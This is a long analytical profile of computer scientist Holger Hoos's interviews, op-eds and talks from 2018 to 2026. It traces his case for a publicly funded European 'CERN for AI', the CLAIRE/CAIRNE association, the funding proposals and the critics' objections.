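# Holger Hoos's interviews, op-eds and talks on European AI strategy, 2018–2026

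## Who Holger Hoos is and where he has made his case

Holger Hoos is a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Since 2018 he has argued publicly that Europe needs one large, publicly funded research centre for artificial intelligence, linked to a network of other centres. He calls this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He has made the case in newspapers, on radio and television, at conferences and directly to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs the EU's research funding.

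Hoos began making his case more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) a mass product. He was still making it in January 2026. By then the EU had its own "CERN for AI", and Hoos was disputing that it deserved the name. His statements over this period allow a fairly direct test of how much the idea changed when the technology did.

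Twelve countries founded the original CERN by treaty in 1954. Its member states share the cost of particle accelerators, today mainly the Large Hadron Collider, and physicists from universities around the world come to use them. Hoos and the Commission later disagreed about which of CERN's features an AI laboratory would have to copy.

### From Vancouver to Aachen

Hoos studied at TU Darmstadt, finished his doctorate in 1996 and was a full professor at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver from 2000 to 2016, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's profile *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2022*. He then became professor of machine learning at Leiden University in the Netherlands, where he began his campaign. In November 2021 the foundation chose him for a Humboldt Professorship, which brings leading researchers from abroad to German universities.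 The award is worth €5 million, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Media Coverage Information Package*, his chair's press kit. He started building a research group in Aachen in January 2022 and helps run the university's AI Center. He has kept his professorship at Leiden, now part-time, and an adjunct post in Vancouver.

His scientific reputation rests largely on automated machine learning (AutoML). Hoos counts himself among its originators in *General information*, the biography on his own website. Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will need a second operation. Somebody has to prepare the data, pick a learning algorithm and set its hyperparameters, which are settings the algorithm does not adjust for itself during training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Specialists have long done much of this by trial and error. An AutoML system tests combinations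 of algorithm and settings, measures how well each performs and uses the results to choose what to try next. The hospital then needs less of a specialist's time, and perhaps one with less expertise. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation notes that IBM and Amazon both use Hoos's work in the field commercially.

The foundation's case for AutoML is that too few people know how to build AI systems, so the technology may end up benefiting a small group or creating monopolies. Hoos's case for a public European laboratory applies a similar worry to continents and companies. Industrial policy is a different field from AutoML, though, and Hoos speaks about what Europe should spend, and on what kind of institution, as a scientist with long experience of research funding rather than as a specialist. Other people with comparable experience have disagreed with him.

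Hoos also has standing within the profession. EurAI, the European association of AI researchers, lists him as its president, and he had been its vice-president since 2020. In 2021 he became editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, a post he has since given up. He wrote in *Outreach & service*, a page from about 2021, that he was advising the Commission as a senior expert on international outreach and sitting on advisory boards for the German government's AI centres and the Flemish government's AI research programme.

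### CLAIRE, now CAIRNE

Hoos has campaigned mostly through the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe (CLAIRE), which he founded in 2018 with Morten Irgens, then vice rector of Oslo Metropolitan University, and Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). On 18 June 2018, the three published an appeal signed by some 600 researchers and other supporters. They did most of the early work themselves, unpaid, with help from their home institutions, according to CLAIRE's *About* page. CLAIRE became a non-profit association under Belgian law on 31 January 2020 (Hoos's biography gives 2019), and Hoos has chaired its board since February 2020. CLAIRE is headquartered in The Hague and has offices in seven other European cities.

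Before it changed its name to CAIRNE, CLAIRE counted over 400 member research groups and institutes, which together employed more than 24,000 people in 37 countries. CAIRNE later put the figures at over 500 groups, 27,000 employees and 39 countries. The employee figures count the member groups' staff, so they do not show how many people support any particular proposal or budget. A little over 4,000 individuals have put their own names to the association's aims, and most of them signed a general statement about European excellence in AI. The association estimates that its supporters represent the vast majority of Europe's AI community.

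After using "CLAIRE" for five years without trouble, the association learned that someone else held the trademark rights to it, and on its lawyers' advice switched to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern". L3S, a German research centre and member of the association, dates the switch to 1 October 2024. The full legal name and the mission stayed the same. RWTH Aachen University still used "CLAIRE" in the December 2024 edition of Hoos's press kit.

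TU Delft reproduces CLAIRE's motto: "Excellence across all of AI. For all of Europe. With a Human-Centred Focus." The first part is about scientific scope. CLAIRE wanted money for machine reasoning and robotics as well as machine learning, whereas ELLIS, a network forming at about the same time, concentrated on machine learning. Hoos has relied on the last part, the human-centred focus, ever since.

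Hoos uses "human-centred AI" to mean AI designed to augment human intelligence rather than replace it. In DFKI's press release for the launch in June 2018, he asked for "AI that complements human intelligence rather than replaces it", and for systems that help people overcome their limitations and biases. The biography on his website describes his research in almost the same words. In a 2025 interview about a possible AI bubble in the United States, he again saw AI's main potential in assistive systems, according to the summary in *Disillusionment in the US*, published by JARA (a research alliance between RWTH and the nearby national laboratory Forschungszentrum Jülich).

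The definition is a loose test of which systems to build. A program that drafts letters for a lawyer complements the lawyer but may well replace the clerk. Hoos adds two companion phrases, "AI for Good" and "AI for All". By the second he means uses of AI that benefit everyone with a stake in them, rather than bringing profit to a few. That narrows the test somewhat but leaves open how to measure who gains.

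### Interviews, op-eds, statements and talks

Hoos has made his public case most often in interviews, usually in a few quoted sentences in a newspaper or a few minutes on regional television. He develops the argument at more length in op-eds, which he often writes with Irgens and regularly publishes in *Science|Business*, a Brussels outlet that covers research policy. The association issues its own statements and press releases. Hoos also gives talks, many of them to politicians and officials, from the EU level down to town councils.

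No complete catalogue exists, but three lists together cover most of the period. CLAIRE's *Press Releases* page holds 20 releases, from June 2018 to April 2024. The September 2025 edition of the RWTH press kit lists a sample of 34 broadcast and print items. His chair keeps a longer media list on its website, which starts in January 2024 and had 57 items by the end of September 2026.

| Year | CLAIRE: press releases | RWTH Aachen University: press kit sample | RWTH Aachen University: chair's media list |
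| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 4 | 3 | not covered |
| 2019 | 5 | 0 | not covered |
| 2020 | 5 | 0 | not covered |
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | not covered |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 | not covered |
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | not covered |
| 2024 | 1 (to April) | 11 | 21 |
| 2025 | not covered | 15 (to September) | 22 |
| 2026 | not covered | not covered | 14 (to September) |

It is probably partly true that the association made the case publicly up to 2020 and Hoos himself took over from 2023. By then he had moved to Germany and had a prestigious title and a press contact, and after ChatGPT newsrooms wanted professors who could explain AI.

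The press kit is a selection made in Aachen, where Hoos arrived only in 2022, so the three zeros in its column do not mean that he fell silent. CLAIRE's *Media Coverage* page fills the gap with items such as a January 2020 interview with *Computer Weekly*, in which Hoos argued that British and EU researchers should keep working together on AI after Brexit. The coverage listed there clusters around events. More than twenty entries date from June 2018, from Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Smaller bursts followed when CLAIRE's headquarters opened in December 2019 and when the Commission awarded funding in March 2020. Coverage in 2022 was thin.

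Counting items also overstates the number of separate occasions. Five entries on the chair's list are dated 16 February 2024. Four of them concern Microsoft's plans to invest in Germany, and the fifth reports his demand for a European centre. Several of these reports are based on an interview that RWTH's own press office had conducted with Hoos. The lists mix genres, too. The press kit includes a 2018 editorial from *The Economist*, which CLAIRE answered with a memorandum for decision makers.

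The subjects Hoos discusses in interviews depend partly on what the interviewers want to know. Going by the titles, about half of the 22 items from 2025 deal with Europe's position in AI, with subjects such as the JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich, the EU's action plan, and independence from the United States and China. Only three of the 14 items from 2026 do. Broadcasters that year asked him about AI out of control, AI incidents and the future of jobs, and one radio programme devoted an item to his heckelphone, a rare low relative of the oboe. A change in the subjects he talks about is weak evidence of a change in his views. The op-eds are better evidence, because he and his co-authors choose the subject, and so are cases where an interviewer asked him much the same question years apart.

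The op-eds also have a drawback, because Hoos seldom signs them alone. When he and Irgens sign a piece, its wording is something both could accept, and outsiders can't tell who wrote which sentence. This is even more of a problem with papers from the association, which has to keep a board and hundreds of member groups together. CLAIRE lists its 2023 "Viewpoint" in *Science|Business* without naming an author. It is reasonable to treat such texts as positions Hoos endorsed, but less reasonable to rely on their exact wording.

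Language is another obstacle for readers outside Germany. Of the 57 titles on the chair's list, 50 are in German, and five of the seven English ones come from *Science|Business*. Some of the newspaper articles are behind paywalls, and for those the older press kit refers readers to quotations that CLAIRE selected for its website.

Hoos's talks are less well documented than his interviews and op-eds. In December 2025 he gave a keynote called "Technological Sovereignty and the Future of AI Made in Europe" at a conference of the Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI) in Potsdam. HPI's published programme lists the keynote as a fifteen-minute slot after lunch and includes him on a morning panel with a state secretary and a manager from Google, but it contains no account of what he said. A statement he made at the European Parliament in 2023 appears in the press kit as a link to a LinkedIn post.

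RWTH Aachen University tells journalists that Hoos must approve, comment on or correct literal quotations, even when the deadline is close. Approval of this kind is common in German journalism, and it helps readers follow a policy argument, because a printed quotation is likely to be what he meant and he cannot easily disown it later. But if he said something sharper or more doubtful in the conversation and then smoothed it out, the printed version will not show it. The rule does not apply to live broadcasts. RWTH itself published eight items on the chair's list, and in those his employer was asking the questions.

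### What his side stands to gain

Hoos asks governments to spend heavily on AI research, and he chairs CLAIRE, an association of AI researchers. CLAIRE says that it represents its members' interests and takes part in funding calls under Horizon, the EU's research programme. TU Delft says one of CLAIRE's aims is to guide the EU and national administrations in allocating AI research funding.

In March 2020 the Commission awarded €50 million to five consortia, four of which CLAIRE members coordinated, according to DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*. The release described the money as seed funding to prepare for much larger investments. Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of "seed funding"* (2020) reported that four of the consortia were new networks of research centres and that CLAIRE led three of them. Hoos led the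 fifth consortium, which was responsible for coordinating the networks and dealing with the Commission on their behalf.

His present university also has a stake. The JUPITER AI Factory at Jülich helps companies and researchers use Europe's first exascale supercomputer, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Europe's AI Booster*, the factory runs on about €55 million of EU, federal and state money, and RWTH's AI Center is one of its main partners. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, also lists the center as a partner. Hoos played a significant part in setting up the factory, according to his Rise of AI speaker biography, *Prof. Dr. Holger Hoos*. When Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, visited it, he was in the group photograph that Scientific Computing World printed. In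 November 2025 he also explained in the *Aachener Zeitung*, the local paper, why an AI gigafactory, a far larger EU-backed computing centre, would be important for the region.

Hoos's interest in the funding does not make his argument wrong. Almost anyone qualified to judge what AI research needs works somewhere that could receive the money, including his critics in other research networks. His interest matters most when he says how much Europe should spend and what kind of organisation should spend it, because readers have to rely heavily on his judgement on those points. It matters less when he describes what the Commission has or has not built, since anyone can check that against published documents.

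Audiences may not always know that Hoos chairs CAIRNE. RWTH Aachen University requires journalists to mention the university and the Humboldt Foundation, and its preferred caption reads "Alexander von Humboldt Professor for AI, RWTH Aachen University". The press kit lists the CAIRNE chairmanship among his positions, but journalists don't have to mention it.

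## 2018–2022: the call for a central European AI hub

European governments had already promised money for AI when Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek published their appeal on 18 June 2018. In April, 25 countries had pledged to increase and coordinate their research funding, and two weeks later the Commission outlined plans worth about €20 billion. The appeal was therefore largely about how to spend the money. "[L]et us be smart about how we use it," Slusallek said in DFKI's *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*. The three wanted a large central hub, with computing, data and experimental equipment that laboratories could not otherwise get, and a network of strong regional centres around it.

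According to DFKI, the signatories included 102 fellows of EurAI, and the first 150 had an average h-index above 45 (an h-index of 45 means 45 papers with at least 45 citations each). Senior people in the field clearly wanted more research money and better coordination. Their signatures are weaker evidence that they supported the hub itself, because the founders had deliberately left its organisation and financing open.

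According to CLAIRE, the launch made the front page of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and Hoos appeared that evening on the eight o'clock news of the Dutch public broadcaster NOS. He argued there, according to Leiden University's *'Europe loses AI battle'* (2018), that Europe was losing students and scientists to the United States and China, and that a first-rate research institute could reverse this. He doubted that AI developed only in those two countries would come with the attention to responsible use that Europeans consider necessary. He also envied physicists because, in his view, they had acted as one community while AI researchers had not.

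### The loss of talent

The shortage of AI researchers was partly self-reinforcing, according to Leiden University. Computer science and applied mathematics had become popular, and teaching the new students took AI experts' time away from research. Some universities responded by capping admissions, which meant fewer future specialists just when employers wanted more of them. Meanwhile, American and Chinese employers were offering higher salaries and better facilities.

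In December 2018, commenting on a report by the scientific publisher Elsevier, Hoos said he was "deeply concerned" about a brain drain from European universities that was "progressing at an alarming rate". The figures in Times Higher Education's *Warning over brain drain of European AI talent to industry* (2018) are less dramatic. Over 20 years, the share of academics leaving Europe for more than two years had exceeded the share arriving by one percentage point. Europe still published more AI research than China, though Elsevier expected that to change soon.

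The evidence was stronger on moves from universities to companies. The largest net flow over the previous five years was from academia worldwide into American industry, and Europe's universities were losing people to companies both in Europe and abroad. Someone who leaves a university in Leiden for a company in Munich is a loss to teaching and open research, but not to Europe. Nick Jennings, then vice-provost for research at Imperial College London, shared Hoos's worry and suggested joint contracts with companies and salary top-ups for researchers, neither of which needed a new institute.

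By May 2019 Hoos was saying that Europe was "losing ground every week". In Times Higher Education's *Europe ‘losing ground’ to US and China on AI research* (2019), he also warned that Europe might come to depend on AI developed elsewhere, and compared this to an economy that had to import all its aircraft, cars and mobile phones. He made this argument three and a half years before ChatGPT, after which it became much more prominent. He said the public should pay for research, if only to secure free access to the most advanced work. He also said that he heard too little from the European Commission, and that what he did hear was "by far not ambitious enough".

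Hoos also connected the talent shortage to safety. As demand for AI grew, he expected employers to give the work to people who did not understand the systems they were building. He expanded on this a month later in *A scientist's opinion*, an interview for the European Science-Media Hub, the European Parliament's service for science journalists. He said that people tend to overestimate what computers can do for them, and that the risk would grow once the systems began to behave like humans. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that AI would take over, or take all the jobs, in the near future.

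The interview was mainly about education. Hoos recommended Finland's effort to teach its population about AI as a model for other countries, and said politicians needed such teaching too. He had heard that only three members of the German Bundestag had basic knowledge of computer science, and concluded that parliaments depend heavily on outside experts. The figure is hearsay, but his conclusion hardly depends on the exact number.

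### National programmes and Brexit

In its *Memo on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe*, a September 2018 reply to *The Economist*, CLAIRE argued for a European response to the talent shortage rather than leaving each country to try to keep its own researchers. It wrote that weakly coordinated national programmes could not compete globally, and that an alliance of the few richest countries would leave out much of the continent's talent. Hoos's usual term for what Europe lacked was "critical mass".

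Brexit threatened to make the problem worse. In February 2019 Hoos helped initiate an open letter in which 450 researchers from 33 countries asked the EU, the British government and others to keep cooperating on AI whatever their future relationship (Leiden University, *AI researchers stress importance of collaborations with UK*, 2019). In January 2020 he argued in Computer Weekly's *UK and EU AI communities will only be globally significant* that separating British researchers from the rest would leave two communities, each too small to compete. He wanted CLAIRE to serve Europe as a geographical region, but he wanted the hub to be in a place committed to the EU, because much of the money would come from there. That would presumably rule out Britain as the host, though British researchers could still use the hub.

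Hoos never set a threshold for critical mass, but he told Computer Weekly that the EU's plan to reach €20 billion a year was "barely enough", though of the right magnitude. By the Commission's figures, Europe had invested €3.2 billion in AI research and innovation in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. Hoos had in mind more than €1 billion a year for academic, curiosity-driven research alone. He worried that governments would spread the money so thinly that even a very large sum would have little effect.

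### A hub without permanent scientists

The founders, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, described the hub in most detail in their 2018 plan, *A European Vision for AI*. It would have a large data and computing centre, robotics laboratories, test facilities for uses such as autonomous transport and agriculture, and a collection of datasets open to researchers across Europe. Programmers and technicians would work there permanently, while scientists would keep their posts at home and come for limited periods, for example on sabbatical, to work on joint projects.

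The founders hoped this arrangement would avoid causing a brain drain of their own. In *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene*, an article in the Dutch computing magazine *I/O Magazine* (Riksen, 2018), Hoos said that CLAIRE did not want "a new elite institute" that would deprive countries of their leading AI researchers. Frank van Harmelen, an AI professor in Amsterdam who joined him in the interview, argued for a shared site on economic grounds. He said that researchers needed infrastructure on Google's scale and that it made no sense to build it several times in different countries.

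CERN appealed to CLAIRE's founders partly as a way of organising people. Physicists at many universities decide together which questions matter, design experiments jointly and publish under a name the public recognises. Hoos told Riksen about the "fantastic hallway conversations" at CERN and said that matching its brand recognition would be "a smashing success for Europe". But Hoos and colleagues also acknowledged from the start much of what critics would later say about the comparison, writing that CLAIRE would be more distributed than CERN, with "less need for reliance on a single experimental facility".

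The visiting arrangement also has a drawback. The hub would not offer a permanent job to a researcher tempted by one at Google, so it could help keep that person in Europe only indirectly, through equipment, colleagues and grants. The founders wanted the grants to be generous and require little paperwork, and pointed to a German scheme that gave established researchers up to €1.25 million based on a five-page proposal. Europe could set up such a scheme without building a hub.

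### All of AI, including reasoning

CLAIRE demanded money for every branch of AI in 2018, when machine learning was getting most of the attention. A machine learning system finds patterns in examples, while an automated reasoning system works out what follows from stated facts and rules. Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven, a supporter quoted by DFKI, said that expecting machine learning to deliver all of AI was like expecting the invention of rubber tyres to lead to better engines. His example of an application that may need both learning and reasoning was the self-driving car, which can learn to recognise what is on the road but also has to reason about traffic regulations.

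Hoos and colleagues added a reason connected with human-centred AI. They argued that people will trust a system more readily if it can explain its conclusions, and they thought such explanations would require combining several techniques. CLAIRE's memo presented breadth as a European advantage, because Canada and others had concentrated on machine learning while Europe had leading experts in machine learning, reasoning, planning and robotics.

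Breadth also suited CLAIRE as an organisation, since its member groups worked in all these fields and would all have qualified for funding. This organisational interest doesn't refute the scientific argument for breadth. But ChatGPT was a product of machine learning on a very large scale, and it supported the founders' call for big computers much sooner than their call for breadth.

### The "lighthouse centre" and the objection from ELLIS

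In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI for public consultation, proposing a "lighthouse centre" of research that would attract the best talent and give Europe the scale it lacked. The next day CLAIRE declared that the Commission had adopted all the key parts of CLAIRE's vision. Hoos said in DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research* that funding for all areas of AI, across all of Europe and with a human-centred focus, was "precisely what CLAIRE has been advocating". Irgens was a little less enthusiastic and asked for more short-term action.

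The Commission had not yet decided what the lighthouse centre would be. Hoos told Times Higher Education that he envisaged an institute hosting up to 800 researchers (*Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’*, 2020). But ELLIS wanted a network of laboratories like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has sites in several countries. Its scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, said that people now put so many needs under the label of AI that no single organisation could address them all.

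At first, ELLIS and CLAIRE endorsed each other's proposals and coordinated their efforts, Riksen reported in October 2018. That December, Science|Business covered the launch of ELLIS, which planned physical laboratories in a handful of countries. Anna-Lena Rüland of University College London later interviewed people involved for a study of CLAIRE's lobbying. In *How to lobby for large international science projects*, she writes that ELLIS had no interest in supporting a rival proposal because the EU had limited money for AI and any research infrastructure would be expensive.

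The critics Rüland interviewed, some of them from ELLIS, also had a substantive objection. CERN needs one site because its particles circulate in one enormous machine, but AI researchers can use a computer in another country from their desks. Training a very large model requires many chips with fast connections between them, which is a reason to build some big machines, but Europe could put those machines in several places and leave the researchers where they were. Some critics added that the political circumstances that led to CERN no longer existed. Rüland notes the irony that the promoters of the molecular biology laboratory that ELLIS took as its model had once borrowed CERN's name themselves.

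CLAIRE's answer relied mainly on people. To compete with companies like Google, Hoos told Times Higher Education, "sometimes you just have to get the right people together". CLAIRE had already said in its 2018 memo that a loose network without a hub would probably be ineffective. Hoos offered the temporary placements to governments that might fear a central site would undercut their national strategies: leading researchers would receive sizeable grants and in return spend part of their time at the hub.

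This addresses the worry about poaching, but it requires many researchers. If 800 people were to be at the hub at any time and each came for three months a year, about 3,200 would have to take part. The benefit of proximity is also hard to measure. The founders compared the hub to an extended version of Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre where computer scientists meet for seminars. If meeting is the main purpose, several such centres might achieve it at lower cost. The case for one big site is stronger where researchers need equipment that is impractical to duplicate, and the critics and CLAIRE disagreed on that point. The dispute resurfaced in 2024 over the plan for a distributed institute called EDIRAS.

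Five days after the white paper came out, before the details were available, Hoos and two other professors based in the Netherlands called on the Dutch government to invest in AI at once and do everything it could to bring the lighthouse centre to the country. In *Nederland, pak die kans met kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Netherlands, seize this opportunity with AI"), an op-ed in *de Volkskrant*, Hoos, Verheij and van den Hoven (2020) cited CLAIRE's presence in The Hague in support of the bid and wrote that Europe could take the lead in regulating AI. Verheij works on AI and law and van den Hoven on ethics, so the emphasis on regulation may not be mainly Hoos's.

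CLAIRE's formal reply to the consultation followed in June, with ten recommendations, which AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) prints in full. The most important for the hub was the last. CLAIRE asked the Commission to give the lighthouse centre large-scale data and computing infrastructure, to avoid moving talent permanently from where Europe needed it, and to choose the site by politically neutral criteria. Elsewhere in the list, CLAIRE asked for:

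- swift and substantial investment alongside regulation, including in foundational research, because Europe could not lead in regulating AI without leading in AI
- simpler funding procedures that favour researchers with a record of excellence or clear potential
- publicly funded research on a scale that could compete with large American and Chinese companies
- a definition of AI close to the usual scientific one, so that neither support nor regulation would miss its target

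Hoos called the white paper "a compelling blueprint" but said the Commission still had to work out how to favour excellence while supporting the broader network. That balance is hard for any European research programme to strike, and it was particularly awkward for Hoos as chairman of an association with several hundred member groups.

### Parliament and the draft AI Act

Politicians had begun using the phrase by March 2021, when the Swedish MEP Jörgen Warborn said at a European Parliament hearing that the EU should "commit to a CERN for AI" (Science|Business, *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings on risk*, 2021). The article does not mention Hoos, but he had told Computer Weekly more than a year earlier that CLAIRE members were talking to MEPs about the hub, so the association may well have contributed to politicians' use of the phrase.

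A month after the hearing, the Commission proposed the AI Act, a law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. CLAIRE submitted feedback that August, listing five major issues, 12 specific concerns and 14 recommendations. It thought the law's intention was good but that the draft would fail to deliver the intended benefits while "creating downsides of serious concern". It also thought the funding in the accompanying plan was too small for Europe to lead in AI.

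Hoos was milder, at least in public. CLAIRE's announcement does not quote him. Interviewed for a September 2021 Science|Business article on the act, he said EU policymaking was slower than American and Chinese policymaking but praised it for being open to "more voices, and more perspectives". He also said that AI researchers were scarce enough to choose between employers, which put pressure on companies to take ethics seriously. The article's criticism of the draft comes from CLAIRE's document, not from Hoos's quoted remarks.

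### Computers and Canada, 2022

After his move to Aachen, Hoos gave the computer a larger place in an interview with the Humboldt Foundation's magazine. Asked whether a European AI centre would need a giant computer to match CERN's accelerator, he told Scholl in *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, "Absolutely!" He then described a network of machines, with a major one at the European level, smaller ones in individual countries and further capacity at each research site. He said he was spending a million euros on a computer for his own group, but that some research needed far more than any one group could afford. His plan is partly in line with the critics' view, since it spreads the computing over many places, but he still wanted a central hub because people work better in close proximity. He said the pandemic had made that even clearer.

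Speaking now as an employer, Hoos said his professorship gave him enough money, but the people he wanted to hire were scarce, and companies could offer them more data, more computing power and far more expert colleagues. He argued that a "CERN for AI" would be large and prominent enough to make headlines in the *New York Times* and the *South China Morning Post* and draw researchers from all over the world. He saw "a huge gap" between the Commission's ambitions and what Europe was doing to achieve them.

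His example of better policy was Canada, where he used to work. He told Scholl that the country had become an AI superpower with fairly modest investment by putting much of its money into universities and basic research, and that companies had followed. The example is a good argument for public research, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of his programme because Canada had concentrated on deep learning, a branch of machine learning, and CLAIRE had said in 2018 that Europe should avoid that same narrow focus.

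## 2023–2024: generative AI, dependence and a €100 billion proposal

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hoos emphasised the products Europe would have to buy from abroad more than the researchers it was losing. He had warned of such dependence in 2019, but could now point to a product millions of people had used. With Irgens he prepared CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe*, a statement dated 26 June 2023 and subtitled "boost it or lose it". They argued that a few companies outside Europe controlled the new generative models, and that technological dependence on them leads "quickly and necessarily" to economic and geopolitical dependence.

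"Necessarily" is too strong, because a customer who can switch easily between several suppliers is not very dependent on any of them, and CLAIRE did not discuss how hard switching would be. CLAIRE also argued that AI tools reflect a society's values and carry them into schools, hospitals and public services. If so, Europeans have a reason to care who builds the tools even when several companies sell them.

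CLAIRE judged that the EU's investment in AI had "mostly failed". It blamed "a plethora of relatively modest investments" and a mistaken belief that coordinating them would produce large effects. CLAIRE's own members had received some of that money through the research networks funded in 2020. CLAIRE asked for a central facility, longer funding for those networks, individual grants for AI researchers and a senior person in charge of AI at the Commission.

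CLAIRE cited the sequencing of the human genome as a precedent. In its account, governments launched a massive public effort after a company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the genome for short-term profit. But the public Human Genome Project began in 1990, eight years before Celera was founded. This weakens the parallel, because a public project that already has laboratories and data can speed up when a competitor appears, whereas Europe would have been starting from well behind.

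The press kit from RWTH Aachen University lists a statement by Hoos at the European Parliament in mid-2023 on AI as the key to progress in science and engineering. On 7 July he published an op-ed in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* about a turning point for "AI made in Europe", and on 16 October the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview with him titled "We need a CERN for AI".

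That same month, Hoos and Irgens argued in *Science|Business* that the Commission's strategy had failed because of "a lack of scale and focus". They wrote that the Commission in effect handed its money back to the member states in many small investments, largely uncoordinated with the states' own programmes. American companies had instead put large teams, vast computers and enormous amounts of data behind a few clear objectives.

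The figures on computing support them. In September 2024 the Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *CERN for AI*, a plan by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. It counted about 32,000 specialised AI chips in the EU's eight shared supercomputers. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The success of American companies is good evidence that concentrating resources works. It is much weaker evidence that a public laboratory would do as well, because those companies raised their money from investors and customers.

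### The moonshot and its price

On 7 November 2023, CLAIRE proposed a deadline and a budget for the idea in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published jointly with euRobotics, an association of about 250 robotics companies, universities and other organisations. By the end of the decade, Europeans were to have trustworthy alternatives to generative AI systems built elsewhere. "Trustworthy" meant meeting seven criteria that the EU had already defined, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. The systems also had to be multicultural and safe enough to control robots.

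A "CERN for AI" would run the programme from a central hub with permanent technical staff and visiting researchers, much as in the founders' 2018 plan. The product the hub had to deliver and the cost were new.

CLAIRE and euRobotics estimated that the moonshot needed roughly €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or about €16.7 billion a year. They put the annual figure at 12 times CERN's budget and 73% of NASA's. It was also about 10% of the EU budget, although they expected member states and associated countries, including Britain, to pay. They noted that the Apollo programme had cost €240 billion, adjusted for inflation.

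These comparisons show that governments have paid for projects of this size before, but not that this project would cost €100 billion. The two associations didn't break the figure down into chips, electricity, salaries and data, so a reader can't tell what Europe would lose by spending half as much.

Two months later, in Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024), Hoos himself estimated that a public AI model would cost "small billions" of euros, including salaries and the computers to train it. That is probably less than a tenth of the moonshot figure, and he did not explain the difference in the interview. The two figures may be compatible, since the moonshot also covered robotics, test facilities and any later models the hub would need to build by 2030.

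Juijn and colleagues asked for €30–35 billion over three years for computing alone. That is €10–11.7 billion a year, or 60–70% of the moonshot's annual rate, and would come to €60–70 billion over six years. The moonshot's total was therefore roughly in line with what other supporters of a European laboratory thought necessary. Both groups were advocates, though, so the similarity of their figures does not replace an independent costing.

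| Source of the figure | Total | Per year | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics, November 2023 | about €100 billion over six years | about €16.7 billion | the whole moonshot |
| Hoos in Science\|Business, January 2024 | "small billions" | not given | one public model, with staff and computers |
| Commission spokesperson in Science\|Business, January 2024 | not given | €1 billion | planned AI investment through two EU programmes |
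| Juijn and colleagues, September 2024 | €30–35 billion over three years | €10–11.7 billion | computing infrastructure |

Juijn and colleagues also divided the institution differently: they wanted a single hub for people and one to five separate hubs for computers. This plan is compatible with both Hoos's argument that researchers work better together and ELLIS's objection that they can use a computer remotely.

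### A public model

In the January 2024 interview, Hoos explained most clearly what he wanted people at the hub to do. He doubted that European companies such as Mistral AI in France or Aleph Alpha in Germany would ever have the resources to compete with the American giants. He therefore wanted a public model that European companies could build their products on. "I don't think we want to be forced to use Microsoft's or Google's," he said.

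Hoos said that some Commission officials liked the idea but were "under the completely mistaken impression" that one, two or three ordinary EU research projects could pay for it. He wanted a new organisation run by scientists, including social scientists, with a single site where researchers would work only on the project "at least for a few years". This change from the sabbatical visits of 2018 makes sense because building a competitive model is a full-time job, but universities would lose their best people for much longer. Hoos admitted that the project could not match American salaries, but hoped that enough people would come for other reasons, as his own doctoral students had.

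He also thought a smaller, carefully chosen dataset could make up for some of the difference in size. He cited DeepL, a German translation company that he believed competed with Google Translate by using better data. But translation is a narrow task, and DeepL's success does not show that the same approach would produce a competitive general-purpose model.

Hoos said that language models made too many errors to be useful for "all but the most trivial programming exercises", and he doubted that they could easily be trained to do better. That assessment soon looked wrong, as within two years professional programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents. He was more accurate in saying that models needed to reason as well as predict text, but developers got much of the improvement from further machine learning, not from the separate reasoning techniques that CLAIRE's founders had expected to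 need.

Science|Business recalled earlier large EU technology projects such as Quaero, a Franco-German attempt to rival Google Search, and Gaia-X, a long-delayed plan for European data infrastructure. Hoos acknowledged that such experiences had made the Commission cautious, but cited Airbus, CERN and Apollo as successes. Science|Business also warned that a model that had to be reliable, ethical, useful to small firms and suitable for robots might never satisfy everyone or get finished. Hoos said European bureaucracy worried him, but less than technological dependence did.

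In February 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest about €3.2 billion in Germany, partly in data centres in the Rhineland mining area near Aachen. Hoos discussed the investment alongside a "CERN for AI" in an interview with his university, then on regional television that week and on the ZDF evening news in March. The data centres would add computing power in Germany, but Microsoft would own it, so by the standard Hoos had set in January the dependence would remain.

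### Risk and regulation

Hoos's best-known line on regulation from this period, "regulation without innovation will fail to solve this problem", comes from a CLAIRE statement and refers only to the problem of dependence on foreign AI. In the same statement, CLAIRE expected the AI Act to protect people from harmful uses "at least to some measure". CLAIRE had been linking regulation to investment since at least 2020, and ChatGPT made that argument more urgent.

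He did think companies had been careless. In June 2024 the German online magazine *Telepolis* interviewed him about AI as a tool for manipulation in a year of many elections. The headline was his remark that we had released AI systems without understanding their risks well. In January he had told Science|Business that the big companies put restraints on their systems "more or less as band aids", and that no one really understood the systems underneath.

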